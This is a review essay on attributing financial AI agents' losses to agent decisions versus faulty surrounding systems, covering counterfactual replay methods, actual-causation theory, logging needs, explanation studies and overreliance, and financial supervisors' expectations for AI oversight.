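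Nobody has yet shown that these replays find the right step in real financial failures. Shah checked the program on two artificial runs with known causes. That test was necessary, but both runs had only a few steps and a structure that fits the method. Shah cites the poor accuracy of log readers on Who&When but doesn't report the program's accuracy on the same failures. A harder test would be to plant a known fault in a working financial agent, such as a tool that counts shares twice, and check whether the program traces a bad sale to the tool's reply or only to the step at which the agent acted on it.

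## Did the agent or the surrounding system cause the loss?

When a financial AI agent loses money, the cause may be the agent's choice, the system that supplied its information, or a combination of the two. Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, planted known faults in a simulated payment system and checked which methods could find them. The faults were outside the agent, in the messages it receives about whether a customer has paid.

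### Four records of one payment

The simulator comes from an earlier benchmark described in *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026). In it, a merchant has an order and has asked its payment processor to collect the customer's money, which is called a capture. The capture will either settle, meaning the merchant gets the money, or fail. The agent can ship the goods, refund the customer, retry the capture, pass the case to an analyst or close it. It has eight minutes to ship before the customer cancels.

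Four systems record the order: the processor, the merchant's ledger, its order software and its bank statement. Each system receives its own messages about events. The simulator can delay, lose, duplicate or reorder these messages, post only half of a ledger entry, or show the agent an old copy of a record. In one case, the capture settles three minutes after the agent takes over, but the message to the processor's record is lost. That record still shows the payment as pending, so an agent that relies on it may charge the customer twice. The bank statement shows the money one minute after the capture settles.

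The agent can also check the capture directly, which takes five seconds instead of one and bypasses all the messages. The check returns "unknown" until the capture has settled or failed, and the correct result after that.

The loss, L, is the merchant's shortfall compared with a reference agent that knows in advance when and how the capture will end.

### Splitting a loss into three parts

Suppose agent π loses money in world w. Let w₀ be the same case with every message repaired, and let π* be the best agent that has no advance knowledge. In this simulator, π* is a program called the finality gate, which does nothing irreversible until the direct check returns a final result. We take the loss L(π, w), then subtract and add back the same agent's loss in the repaired world and the gate's loss there:

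L(π, w) = [ L(π, w) − L(π, w₀) ] + [ L(π, w₀) − L(π*, w₀) ] + L(π*, w₀)

The first bracket, the infrastructure effect, is how much the faulty messages changed this agent's loss. The second, the policy differential, is how much worse this agent does than the gate when all the messages work. The last term, the residual, is the loss that even the gate can't avoid, usually because the capture's outcome arrives after the shipping deadline. The three parts always add up to the loss because the other terms cancel. Sharma confirmed this on 3,852 episodes, which tests the code, since the equation is true by algebra.

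The infrastructure effect is negative when faults help the agent. Suppose an agent ships as soon as the ledger shows any activity, the order is worth $100, and the capture is going to fail. With working messages, the agent ships goods that cost $60 and never gets paid. In the real episode, the ledger's message is lost, so the agent passes the case to an analyst for $18. If the gate would have lost nothing, the split is

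(18 − 60) + (60 − 0) + 0 = −42 + 60 + 0 = $18

The policy differential can also be negative, because an agent that gambles sometimes beats the gate. This happened in 6.9% of episodes, once by $1,442.60. The three parts are therefore not shares in the usual sense, although they can be written as percentages of the average loss:

| Programmed agent | Mean loss | Infrastructure | Policy | Residual |
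|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships at the first sign of payment | $166.60 | −6.8% | 88.0% | 18.8% |
| Follows a fixed checking procedure | $213.63 | 75.1% | 10.2% | 14.7% |
| Alternates between reading and acting | $134.15 | 59.3% | 17.3% | 23.4% |
| Finality gate | $31.37 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

### The $28 episode

In Sharma's worked example, the agent in the third row handles an order for $24.99. The capture settles, but the processor's record never receives the message. The agent keeps checking that record, finds no settlement and passes the case to an analyst. This costs the merchant $18 for the analyst and about $10 in lost profit on the goods. With all seven faulty messages repaired, the same agent ships the goods and loses nothing. The infrastructure effect is therefore $28, and the other two parts are zero.

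Only two of the seven messages matter: the lost settlement message and a reordered message to the bank statement. Repairing either one removes the whole loss, so they are a joint cause. If v(S) is the loss removed by repairing the messages in S, each of the two has a Shapley value of

φ = ½ (28 − 0) + ½ (28 − 28) = $14

and the other five get nothing.

The second message is a little puzzling, because *FinalityBench* found that reordering changed no agent's decisions. One possible explanation is that repairing a message restores its original arrival time and so also removes any delay. The message labelled "reordered" may therefore have mattered because it was late.

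For comparison, Sharma built an agent-only method, which changes the agent's steps one at a time but not the messages. It attributes the $28 loss to the agent's decision not to ship at the first step. Shipping then would have turned out well, but the agent had no evidence yet that the customer had paid. An agent that always shipped that early would lose the goods whenever a payment capture failed.

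Still, I don't think the agent is as blameless as the three-way split implies. It could have used the direct check, which would have shown the settlement despite the lost message. The gate does this and loses nothing on the same order. The loss therefore needed both the faulty messages and an agent that relied on them. We can see this by comparing the two agents first, in the faulty world, and repairing the messages second:

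L(π, w) = [ L(π, w) − L(π*, w) ] + [ L(π*, w) − L(π*, w₀) ] + L(π*, w₀) = 28 + 0 + 0

This split is just as exact, but it assigns the whole $28 to the agent. The averages also shift. Faulty messages never affect the gate, so in this order the average infrastructure effect is zero for every agent, and the third agent's policy share rises from 17.3% to 76.6%. As with asymmetric Shapley values, the order determines which factor is assigned a joint effect. A firm that reports only the first split would miss the option of making the agent use the check, which may be easier than fixing the messages.

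### What the planted failures measured

To create failures with known causes, Sharma took cases that an agent handled without loss, added faults and confirmed that a loss appeared. Each episode also contained harmless faults as distractors. In an earlier version without them, simply blaming the earliest faulty message was always right. The 545 episodes are of four types:

- In 169, a single faulty message causes the loss.
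- In 126, two faulty messages are a joint cause.
- In 70, two faulty messages overdetermine the loss.
- In 180, the faults are harmless and the agent loses money anyway.

The table shows how often each method's first answer was a true cause, and how many replays it needed per episode:

| Method | Single | Joint | Overdetermined | Agent | Replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change agent steps only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70.5 |
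| Repair one message at a time | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 8.4 |
| Minimal sufficient repair | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Shapley values for messages | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 280.1 |

Minimal sufficient repair looks for the smallest set of messages whose repair removes the loss.

In the paper's planted episodes, the agent-only method attributed to the agent the entire $114,383.40 loss that faulty messages caused. A separate test, with $82,488.60 of recoverable loss, measured the effect of repairing whatever each method identified as the cause. Repairing single messages recovered 82.4% of that loss, or about $68,000. Minimal sufficient repair recovered all of it, and the agent-only method recovered none.

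The agent-only method was certain to score zero because it can change only the agent's steps, so it can name only those steps as causes. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) illustrates the general point with a model of a forest fire that has no variable for lightning, so nobody can use it to conclude that lightning caused the fire. Sharma acknowledges this limit and presents the dollar figures as the measure of what leaving out the surrounding system costs in this simulator. But the recovery of 0% also depends on not counting a change to the agent as a repair. In the $28 episode, adding the direct check to the agent would have recovered the full loss.

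The zeros also don't apply to the published programs that inspired this baseline. For example, Causal Agent Replay can replace a tool's reply, although it looks for the responsible step by resampling the agent's own choices.

The perfect scores in the last two rows mainly confirm that the code works, because Sharma planted faults that produce a loss and the methods are designed to find faults whose repair removes the loss.

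The figure of 2.3 replays is probably optimistic too. With eight faulty messages in random order, the search would need an average of 4.5 replays for a single cause, 3 for a joint cause and 22.5 for an overdetermined one. The overdetermined case takes longest because the search has to try all eight messages alone before it tries pairs. With the planted mix of causes, the average is about 7. Sharma's search may have needed fewer because it tried likely causes early or had fewer candidates. Even 7 replays would be far fewer than exact Shapley values require, since they need all 256 combinations of eight messages.

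### But-for causes and actual causation

The law's but-for test counts A as a cause of B if B would not have happened without A. Repairing one message at a time applies this test to each message. When either of two messages would have been enough to cause a loss, neither passes the test, even though together they caused it.

Minimal sufficient repair applies the test to single messages first, then pairs, then groups of three. "Sufficient" means enough to remove the loss, rather than enough to cause it, so an overdetermined loss needs a set of two messages while a joint cause needs only one. In the $28 episode, the search would stop after finding one of the two messages, which is enough for a repair but leaves out half the explanation.

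Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more general account of actual causation, which concerns what caused one particular event. Halpern revised it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). In the revised version, a set of facts caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing the facts would have prevented the outcome, if we may hold some other variables at the values they actually had.
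3. No smaller set of those facts meets the first two conditions.

When a loss is overdetermined, the pair of faulty messages is the cause and each message is only part of it, but when the loss has a joint cause, each message is a cause by itself. The original definition counted each message as a cause in both situations because it also let the investigator give other variables values they never had.

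Holding other variables at their actual values matters when one fault takes effect before another can. Suppose the agent reads the processor's record after two minutes and the ledger after four, and calls the analyst as soon as either lacks the payment. Both records are wrong, so the agent calls after two minutes and never reads the ledger. If we hold fixed that the ledger prompted no call, repairing the processor's record prevents the call, so the processor's lost message, not the ledger's, was the actual cause. But if only the processor's record were repaired, the agent would read the ledger two minutes later and call the analyst anyway, so the minimal repair includes both messages.

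Researchers don't agree on a single definition of a cause. *What caused what?* (2017) treats two factors together as the cause when both were needed. When either was enough, it treats one or the other as the cause, with no way to say which. Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful. Listing the repairs that would have prevented a loss is probably more useful to the firm than arguing about which fault to call the cause.

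Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a score that distinguishes joint causes from overdetermined ones, which Shapley values do not. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on that cause. Each message in a joint cause, where the loss requires all of them, scores 1, and each message in an overdetermined pair, where either is enough, scores ½.

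Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the average degree of responsibility over the situations a person thought possible when acting. The agent in the $28 episode didn't know the payment had settled, so by this measure it deserves less blame for not shipping than the size of the loss suggests. Chockler and Halpern add that what someone should have known may matter more, and the agent could have checked the payment directly.

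### How much carries over to real agents

*CausalLoss-Fin* is a preprint by a single author, who also chose the simulated faults and costs. Its agents are fixed programs that always act the same way in the same situation, and the study used no language model. Interactions between faults were common in the simulator's ordinary episodes. In 27.8% of 320 episodes with infrastructure loss, the effects of individual repairs didn't add up to the total, and in 5.6% no repair had any effect on its own. These rates depend on how often the simulator produces each fault, so they are not estimates for real payment systems.

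Sharma's earlier paper includes a small test of three of Google's Gemini models on 86 episodes. Another passage, apparently left over from an older draft, still says that no model had been run. The models used the direct check in 99.6% of episodes. Gemini 3.6 Flash made exactly the right decision in 93.0% of episodes, the same as the finality gate, but its mean loss was $13.99, compared with $6.30 for the gate. If language models usually behave this way, and real payment systems offer an equally dependable check, faulty messages may cause a much smaller part of the models' losses than the 59% or 75% found for two of the programmed agents.

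A language model's randomness adds a fourth part to the split. Suppose an agent is rerun many times with the same faulty messages. In 60% of the reruns it calls the analyst and loses $28, and in the rest it ships without loss, so its expected loss is $16.80. If it never loses money when the messages are repaired, the infrastructure effect is $16.80, and the remaining $11.20 of the actual $28 loss is bad luck in the agent's choices.

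### Faults in retrieved documents

In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted faults in the information given to real language models. Their agents answered questions through a series of searches, each of which depended on what the previous ones had found. A financial agent works like this when it looks up a company's largest customer and then that customer's debts. The researchers changed one fact in a retrieved document, let the agent continue, and tested whether different methods could identify the search they had tampered with.

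Many faults did no lasting damage. After a change at the first or second search, the agent still answered correctly about 70% of the time, often because a later search could find the original fact again. Of the runs that failed, the methods identified the right search this often:

| Method | Fault in first search | Fault in second search |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the log | 43% | 49% |
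| Repair one search, keep later ones | 88% | 59% |
| Repair one search, rerun later ones | 92% | 14% |

The last method probably did badly on second-search faults because it tried the first search first and stopped as soon as the answer came out right. When the agent reruns everything after the first search, it searches the clean documents again, so the fault in the second search also disappears and the method wrongly identifies the first search as the cause. Keeping the later searches as they were avoids this problem but can miss an early fault whose effects remain in those searches.

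All three methods had access to the correct answer, and with only 51 failures, the difference between 49% and 59% could be due to chance. The models also ran with their usual randomness, and the researchers did not rerun the agent unchanged as a control, so some answers may have changed by chance. The study supports Sharma's argument for testing faults outside the agent, but it identifies where a fault entered, not how much money it cost.

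### What a firm would have to log

The three-way split requires three losses, and each needs its own records:

| Loss to calculate | Records needed |
|---|---|
| The agent's actual loss | Money received, goods shipped, refunds, fees and later disputes |
| The same agent's loss with repaired messages | The time of every real event; when each message left and reached each system; the agent's model version, settings, instructions, tools and code |
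| The best agent's loss with repaired messages | A reference agent that the firm chose before the incident |

The agent's trace isn't enough for the second row, because it can show that the processor's record listed a payment as pending, but not whether the payment was pending or a message had gone missing. Sharma built 45 pairs of cases to show this. In each pair, all four records match when the agent has to decide and the direct check returns "unknown", but one capture later settles and the other fails. Somebody has to add the final outcome to the log afterwards, with the time it occurred, so that investigators don't blame the agent for ignoring a fact that didn't exist yet.

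Every payment also needs an identifier that stays the same across systems. Without one, a duplicated settlement appears on the bank statement as two lines that could be two real payments. The firm should also store the full content of every tool reply. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tests four tool faults, three of which produce an explicit error. The fourth corrupts a value but keeps its format, so a log that records only whether each call succeeded would miss it.

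Even detailed logs are hard to interpret without replays. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in multi-agent systems and recorded each agent's identity, messages, timing and errors. Given a single trace, the best language model named the right kind of fault only 24.8% of the time. Comparison with a fault-free run of the same task helped identify some faults, such as oversized tool replies, but not a safety check that had wrongly let a request through. A firm should keep logs of normal runs as well as failed ones so that it can compare them.

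Pothuru and colleagues couldn't measure how a planted fault had changed the agent's later searches because they hadn't saved what the agent did at each step after the fault. Every replay needs its own complete log, even one in which the investigator changes nothing.

To replay a case, the firm also needs a simulated version of every tool that moves money, and with a language model it has to run each replay many times. At 100 runs each, 2.3 replays become 230 and 280.1 become about 28,000. *CausalLoss-Fin* could restore a lost message because its simulator had a record of it. A merchant would need the processor's and the bank's records of what they sent, and would probably have to arrange access by contract before anything went wrong. Without those records, the merchant might be able to show that a missing message caused the loss, but not whether the processor failed to send it or the merchant's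 own software dropped it.

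## Do causal explanations help people find faults and judge when to trust?

After a firm traces a loss to a lost message or a false warning, somebody still has to act on the finding. Usually the agent proposes a trade or payment and a person approves it, and an auditor may later review the cases that went wrong. An explanation can help the auditor find the fault, such as a risk tool that counts shares twice. It can also help a trader predict the agent's next action, such as selling again tomorrow if the warning comes back. And it can help a reviewer accept the agent's proposals when they are right and reject them when they are wrong, which researchers call calibrated trust.

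Many studies instead ask people how much they trust the agent. A higher rating is not evidence of any of these benefits, and if the agent performs poorly, a useful explanation should lower the rating.

Counting how often people follow the agent can mislead too. Suppose an agent proposes 100 trades, 80 of them good, and a reviewer decides on each with or without an explanation:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
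|---|---|---|
| Good proposals accepted, of 80 | 68 | 76 |
| Bad proposals accepted, of 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 80 | 82 |

The explanations make the reviewer slightly more accurate. But if each bad trade costs $1,000 and each missed good one costs $300, the cost of the reviewer's mistakes rises from $11,600 to $15,200. Accepting the six extra bad trades is overreliance, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines as accepting an AI system's incorrect output, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate.

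### Predicting what an agent will do next

The best evidence that causal explanations help people comes from a computer game. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) studied an agent that had learned by trial and error to play StarCraft II, a war game in which players build bases and armies. The researchers drew a causal graph of the game by hand, and software learned the strength of each link while the agent trained. A viewer could then ask why the agent had built a supply depot instead of a barracks. The agent had one depot, and the program calculated that with three it would have chosen the barracks. The program then explained that the agent built the depot because having more depots would help it destroy more enemy units and buildings.

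The 120 participants, recruited online, were split into four equal groups and watched clips of the game. One group got no explanations, one got a list of the variables that each action was likely to increase, one got short causal explanations, and one got detailed causal explanations. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so a person who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

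People without explanations averaged 8.53, barely better than that. Those with short causal explanations averaged 10.90, which was 2.4 points higher than with no explanation (95% interval 0.5 to 4.3) and also higher than the 8.97 average for people given lists of variables. People with detailed causal explanations averaged 10.20, but their advantage over those without explanations could have been due to chance. More causal detail therefore did not help, at least for people with little experience of the game.

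Trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that their agent may not have been a trustworthy player. If so, participants were right not to trust it more, even though they could predict it better.

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) removes the need to draw the causal graph by hand. Its program estimates from recorded games how a change in one quantity, such as the number of barracks, affects the others. In a test with eight experienced players of such games, all eight answers about what would happen next were correct when the players could see the causal graph for that moment, compared with four of eight when they saw SHAP values instead.

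This evidence is weaker than it looks. If each expert answered one question in each condition, only four did better in one condition than in the other. All four did better with the graph, but an equally one-sided result would occur by chance one time in eight. Experts could also look back at earlier moments in the game when they had SHAP values but not when they had the graph, so the type of explanation was not the only difference between the conditions. Zhang and colleagues call the results exploratory and acknowledge that they had too few participants for a proper statistical comparison.

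One expert mistakenly saw a contradiction in two arrows that ran in opposite directions between two types of unit, showing that each reduced the other. The experimenter had to explain that the player must choose which type to build. A graph of a market would contain many such loops, and a trader wouldn't have an experimenter to explain them.

### Preferring an explanation

People may also prefer a causal explanation without understanding the agent any better. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) built a structural causal model of the calculation a simulated car uses to plan its driving. Their program searches this model for the variables whose values caused a particular action. About 200 people watched clips of the car and ranked seven explanations of each action, four from the causal method and three from older rules of thumb, by how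 well they thought each would help someone understand the action.

For each kind of information, people preferred the causal version. One older method's explanation for a lane change was that the car "was in the left lane". The causal version added that the car would hit something in that lane within about two seconds and that the right lane was empty. This explanation is clearly better, but it also gives three reasons instead of one, and people may have preferred it for the extra detail. All seven explanations used the word "because", whether or not they came from causal analysis, so people couldn't tell from the wording which reasons were real causes.

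The kind of information in an explanation also mattered. An older method that described the car's situation ranked above causal explanations that described the car's rewards or the likely results of its actions. A firm that switched to a causal method but reported the wrong variables could therefore get explanations that people liked less.

In a second study, also with about 200 people, Nashed and colleagues told some participants that they were passengers and others that they could take over the driving. The two groups rated one type of explanation differently, which suggests that a trader who can cancel an order may want different information from a client who can't. The researchers did not test whether people could predict the car's behavior or work with it, leaving that for future research.

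### Letting a language model question a simulator

The most ambitious of these systems, AXIS, has not yet been tested on people. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how its language model investigates an action by running experiments in a simulator. The model can remove or add a vehicle, change what a vehicle does, or check what a vehicle was doing at a certain moment. It revises its explanation after each experiment and can run up to ten rounds.

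In one scenario, a user asks why vehicle 0 moved to the left lane. The language model removes vehicle 1, and vehicle 0 stays in its lane. The model then puts vehicle 1 back and forces vehicle 0 to keep its lane, which makes the drive slower and less safe. A last test shows that vehicle 2 had no influence. The model's explanation is that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1 had cut in front of it. When the same kind of model is given only a description of the scene, its explanation is that vehicle 1 had moved out of the way and created space.

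Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios. Another language model, Claude 3.5, stood in for the human readers. It compared each explanation with one written by the researchers, scored it for correctness from 1 to 5, and used it to predict the vehicle's next action:

| Model | Correctness, plain | Correctness, AXIS | Next action, plain | Next action, AXIS |
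|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 59% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 | 3.18 | 59% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 | 3.59 | 27% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 | 4.23 | 59% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 59% | 50% |

The correctness scores rose for all five models, but the comparison is biased toward AXIS. For each question, the researchers used the AXIS explanation with the best combined score for correctness and preference from any round, as rated by the same judge, while the plain explanations came from a single attempt. Picking the best of several attempts would have raised the score even if the simulator experiments had added nothing.

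Predictions of the next action improved for two models and got worse for three. Claude predicted 53% of actions correctly without any explanation, and slightly fewer with the AXIS explanations from DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each percentage has a standard error of about 10 or 11 points, and only Llama's improvement is clearly larger than chance variation. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the longer explanations, which mention more causes, confused Claude. Such explanations might well confuse a busy trader too, but only an experiment with traders could show that.

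AXIS also did poorly when another driver behaved irrationally or when a building hid a vehicle. The language models seemed to assume that everyone follows the rules, so they never tried an experiment in which someone broke them. This would be a serious weakness in finance, where prices often move because of people the agent can't see, like the pension fund that was selling the airline's shares. A firm would also need a simulator of how other traders respond, which is much harder to build than a simulator of cars on a road.

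### When an explanation makes bad advice convincing

Explanations can do harm if they make people less critical. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which written explanations that supported an AI system's prediction caused over-reliance. People tended to believe long, plausible explanations without checking closely whether they were accurate or logical.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a related effect in about 6,400 decisions based on census and student data. People followed the AI's prediction more often when they also saw a neutral explanation from a language model than when they saw the prediction alone. The effect was small, and strongly persuasive explanations did not increase it further. The comparison combines good and bad predictions, so it does not show how much of the extra agreement was mistaken.

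*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that people in a loan-approval experiment relied more on the AI and needed less mental effort when it displayed high confidence. Relying more on confident predictions is sensible if they are usually right. But if an agent displays the same confidence after a tool gives it false data, reviewers will check less carefully when they most need to check.

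Causal explanations can also increase overreliance if they stop at the decision cause and that cause is itself a mistake. Suppose the airline agent had written, "I am selling because the risk tool reports that the holding is over its limit." This would have been faithful, but a reviewer would probably have approved the order because it sounds like an excellent reason to sell. To catch the error, the reviewer needed to see that the tool had counted 2,000 shares while the broker's record showed 1,000.

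Researchers have proposed several remedies, such as making people consider the evidence before they see the AI's answer and showing how certain the system is. *Adjust for Trust* tests another, showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, so that the user doesn't dismiss good advice. This requires the system to estimate the user's trust correctly. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that some people rely on a system to avoid responsibility for the result. No explanation can remove that motive for a loan officer who expects blame for overruling the agent but not for agreeing with it.

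### What finance professionals do with explanations

None of these experiments tested causal explanations with loan officers, traders or auditors. Even the loan-approval study used people with little experience of lending, who rated their familiarity with the task at 1.83 out of 5. There seems to be very little evidence on how finance professionals use causal explanations.

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 people who use, build or oversee AI in finance, most of them in Europe. The interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance with the rules as conditions that a system must meet before its explanations matter. One had shown SHAP charts to colleagues on the business side of a bank, who didn't understand the charts because they were used to regression coefficients. The interviewee had to describe whether each factor raised the score,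 lowered it, or had a more complicated effect.

Some interviewees now use language models to translate Shapley values into plain language, and one insisted on checking the output by hand. Financial crime investigators may have only one to three days to close a case, and one interviewee warned that searching for counterfactuals takes a lot of computation with a big model.

An experiment could show whether people would catch more errors, which interviews can't. Researchers could plant a known fault in an agent and give each group of auditors the same trace with a different explanation: feature highlights, the agent's own reasons or the results of replays. They would count how many auditors found the fault, and how many reported faults in traces that had none. If 40% found the fault with highlights and 60% with replays, each group would need about 95 auditors for an 80% chance of detecting the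 difference. Needing so many auditors may be one reason researchers so often settle for online volunteers and ratings.

### What supervisors ask of firms

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that financial supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the AI models they use for critical activities. But supervisors define explainability differently. American regulators define it by how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, while the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority defines it by how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. Neither definition requires a firm to show what would have changed a model's decision.

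Most of the detailed expectations come from rules on model risk, the risk of losses from models that are wrong or misused. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. Only a couple of the guidelines mention explainability directly, but many of their other requirements are hard to meet without it. Firms have to document a model's assumptions and limits, have it independently validated, and monitor it in use. The American guidance of 2011 adds that users should be able to question a model's assumptions when its output makes no sense. Newer American guidance, from 2026, reportedly leaves out generative and agentic AI, so it would not cover an agent built on a large language model.

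International guidance for insurance supervisors suggests that a firm using a complex system could have to deploy tools such as Shapley values or LIME alongside it. The guidance notes that these tools have limits and suggests that insurers consider a simpler model where the risks are high. It also calls for more technical detail for auditors and supervisors than for customers, which fits their different needs.

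Securities regulators have gone further on agents. In May 2026 their international body, IOSCO, published a toolkit for supervising AI in capital markets, which Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes as non-binding and as covering agentic AI. A law firm's summary on Mondaq sets out four levels of human involvement, which would work as follows for the airline agent:

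| Level | What happens to the proposed sale |
|---|---|
| Human in control | A person decides whether to use the proposal at all |
| Human in the loop | The agent sells only if a person approves |
| Human on the loop | The agent sells unless a person objects |
| Human out of the loop | The agent sells without involving anyone |

Whether a reviewer must approve each sale or object to it affects reliance. If the agent sells unless somebody objects, a reviewer who is busy or too trusting lets every sale through, and a reassuring explanation makes an objection even less likely. The toolkit warns that human overseers may rely too much on AI or be unable to oversee some processes adequately. It also warns that complexity can make the root causes of incidents harder to diagnose, and that the components of an agentic system can interact in unexpected ways.

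IOSCO's next step is to review how firms handle governance, disclosure and recordkeeping, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026). Good records are necessary for a causal explanation but not sufficient. The airline agent's trace would show that both the warning and the headline arrived before the order, but not which of them the sale depended on. A firm could therefore give a supervisor a complete record without being able to explain the decision.

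### Would testing and limits do more good?

Some people in finance think firms should worry less about explaining AI and more about testing, limiting and monitoring it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues lean this way. They would let firms use complex models that are hard to explain if the models perform better and adequate safeguards are in place. For models that calculate how much capital a bank needs to absorb losses, they suggest allowing AI only for certain risks, or setting a floor under the result. If the standard formula requires $100 million and the floor is 70%, the bank must hold at least $70 million even if its model calculates $50 million. The floor works even if nobody understands the model. CDBF, a Swiss site on banking law, notes that they would require more explanation for more critical uses, so an internal chatbot would need less than a system that affects customers.

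The same approach would have helped the airline's owner. A rule requiring approval for any order above a tenth of the holding would have stopped the sale, whatever the agent's reasons. A daily comparison of the risk tool's share count with the broker's would have found the double counting before it did any damage. Neither safeguard depends on a reviewer reading an explanation critically, and the evidence on overreliance suggests that many reviewers won't do so.

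Tests, however, find only the faults they happen to trigger. If a fault affects one morning in 1,000, a test on 500 mornings has about a 61% chance of missing it. Monitoring may show that the agent is selling too often, but the firm still has to find out whether the risk tool, the news feed or a new version of the model is the cause. Limits reduce the loss without correcting its cause, and they also block good trades. If a wrong share count is causing bad sales, tightening the limit on order size after each one won't fix the count.

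This disagreement is partly about who needs the explanation. A reviewer with a minute to approve an order may get more from a hard limit and a correct share count than from an account of the agent's reasoning. An engineer who has to prevent false warnings needs to know what caused the last one, and can find out by replaying the sale with the tool's reply corrected. The engineer can then use that replay to test every new version of the agent.
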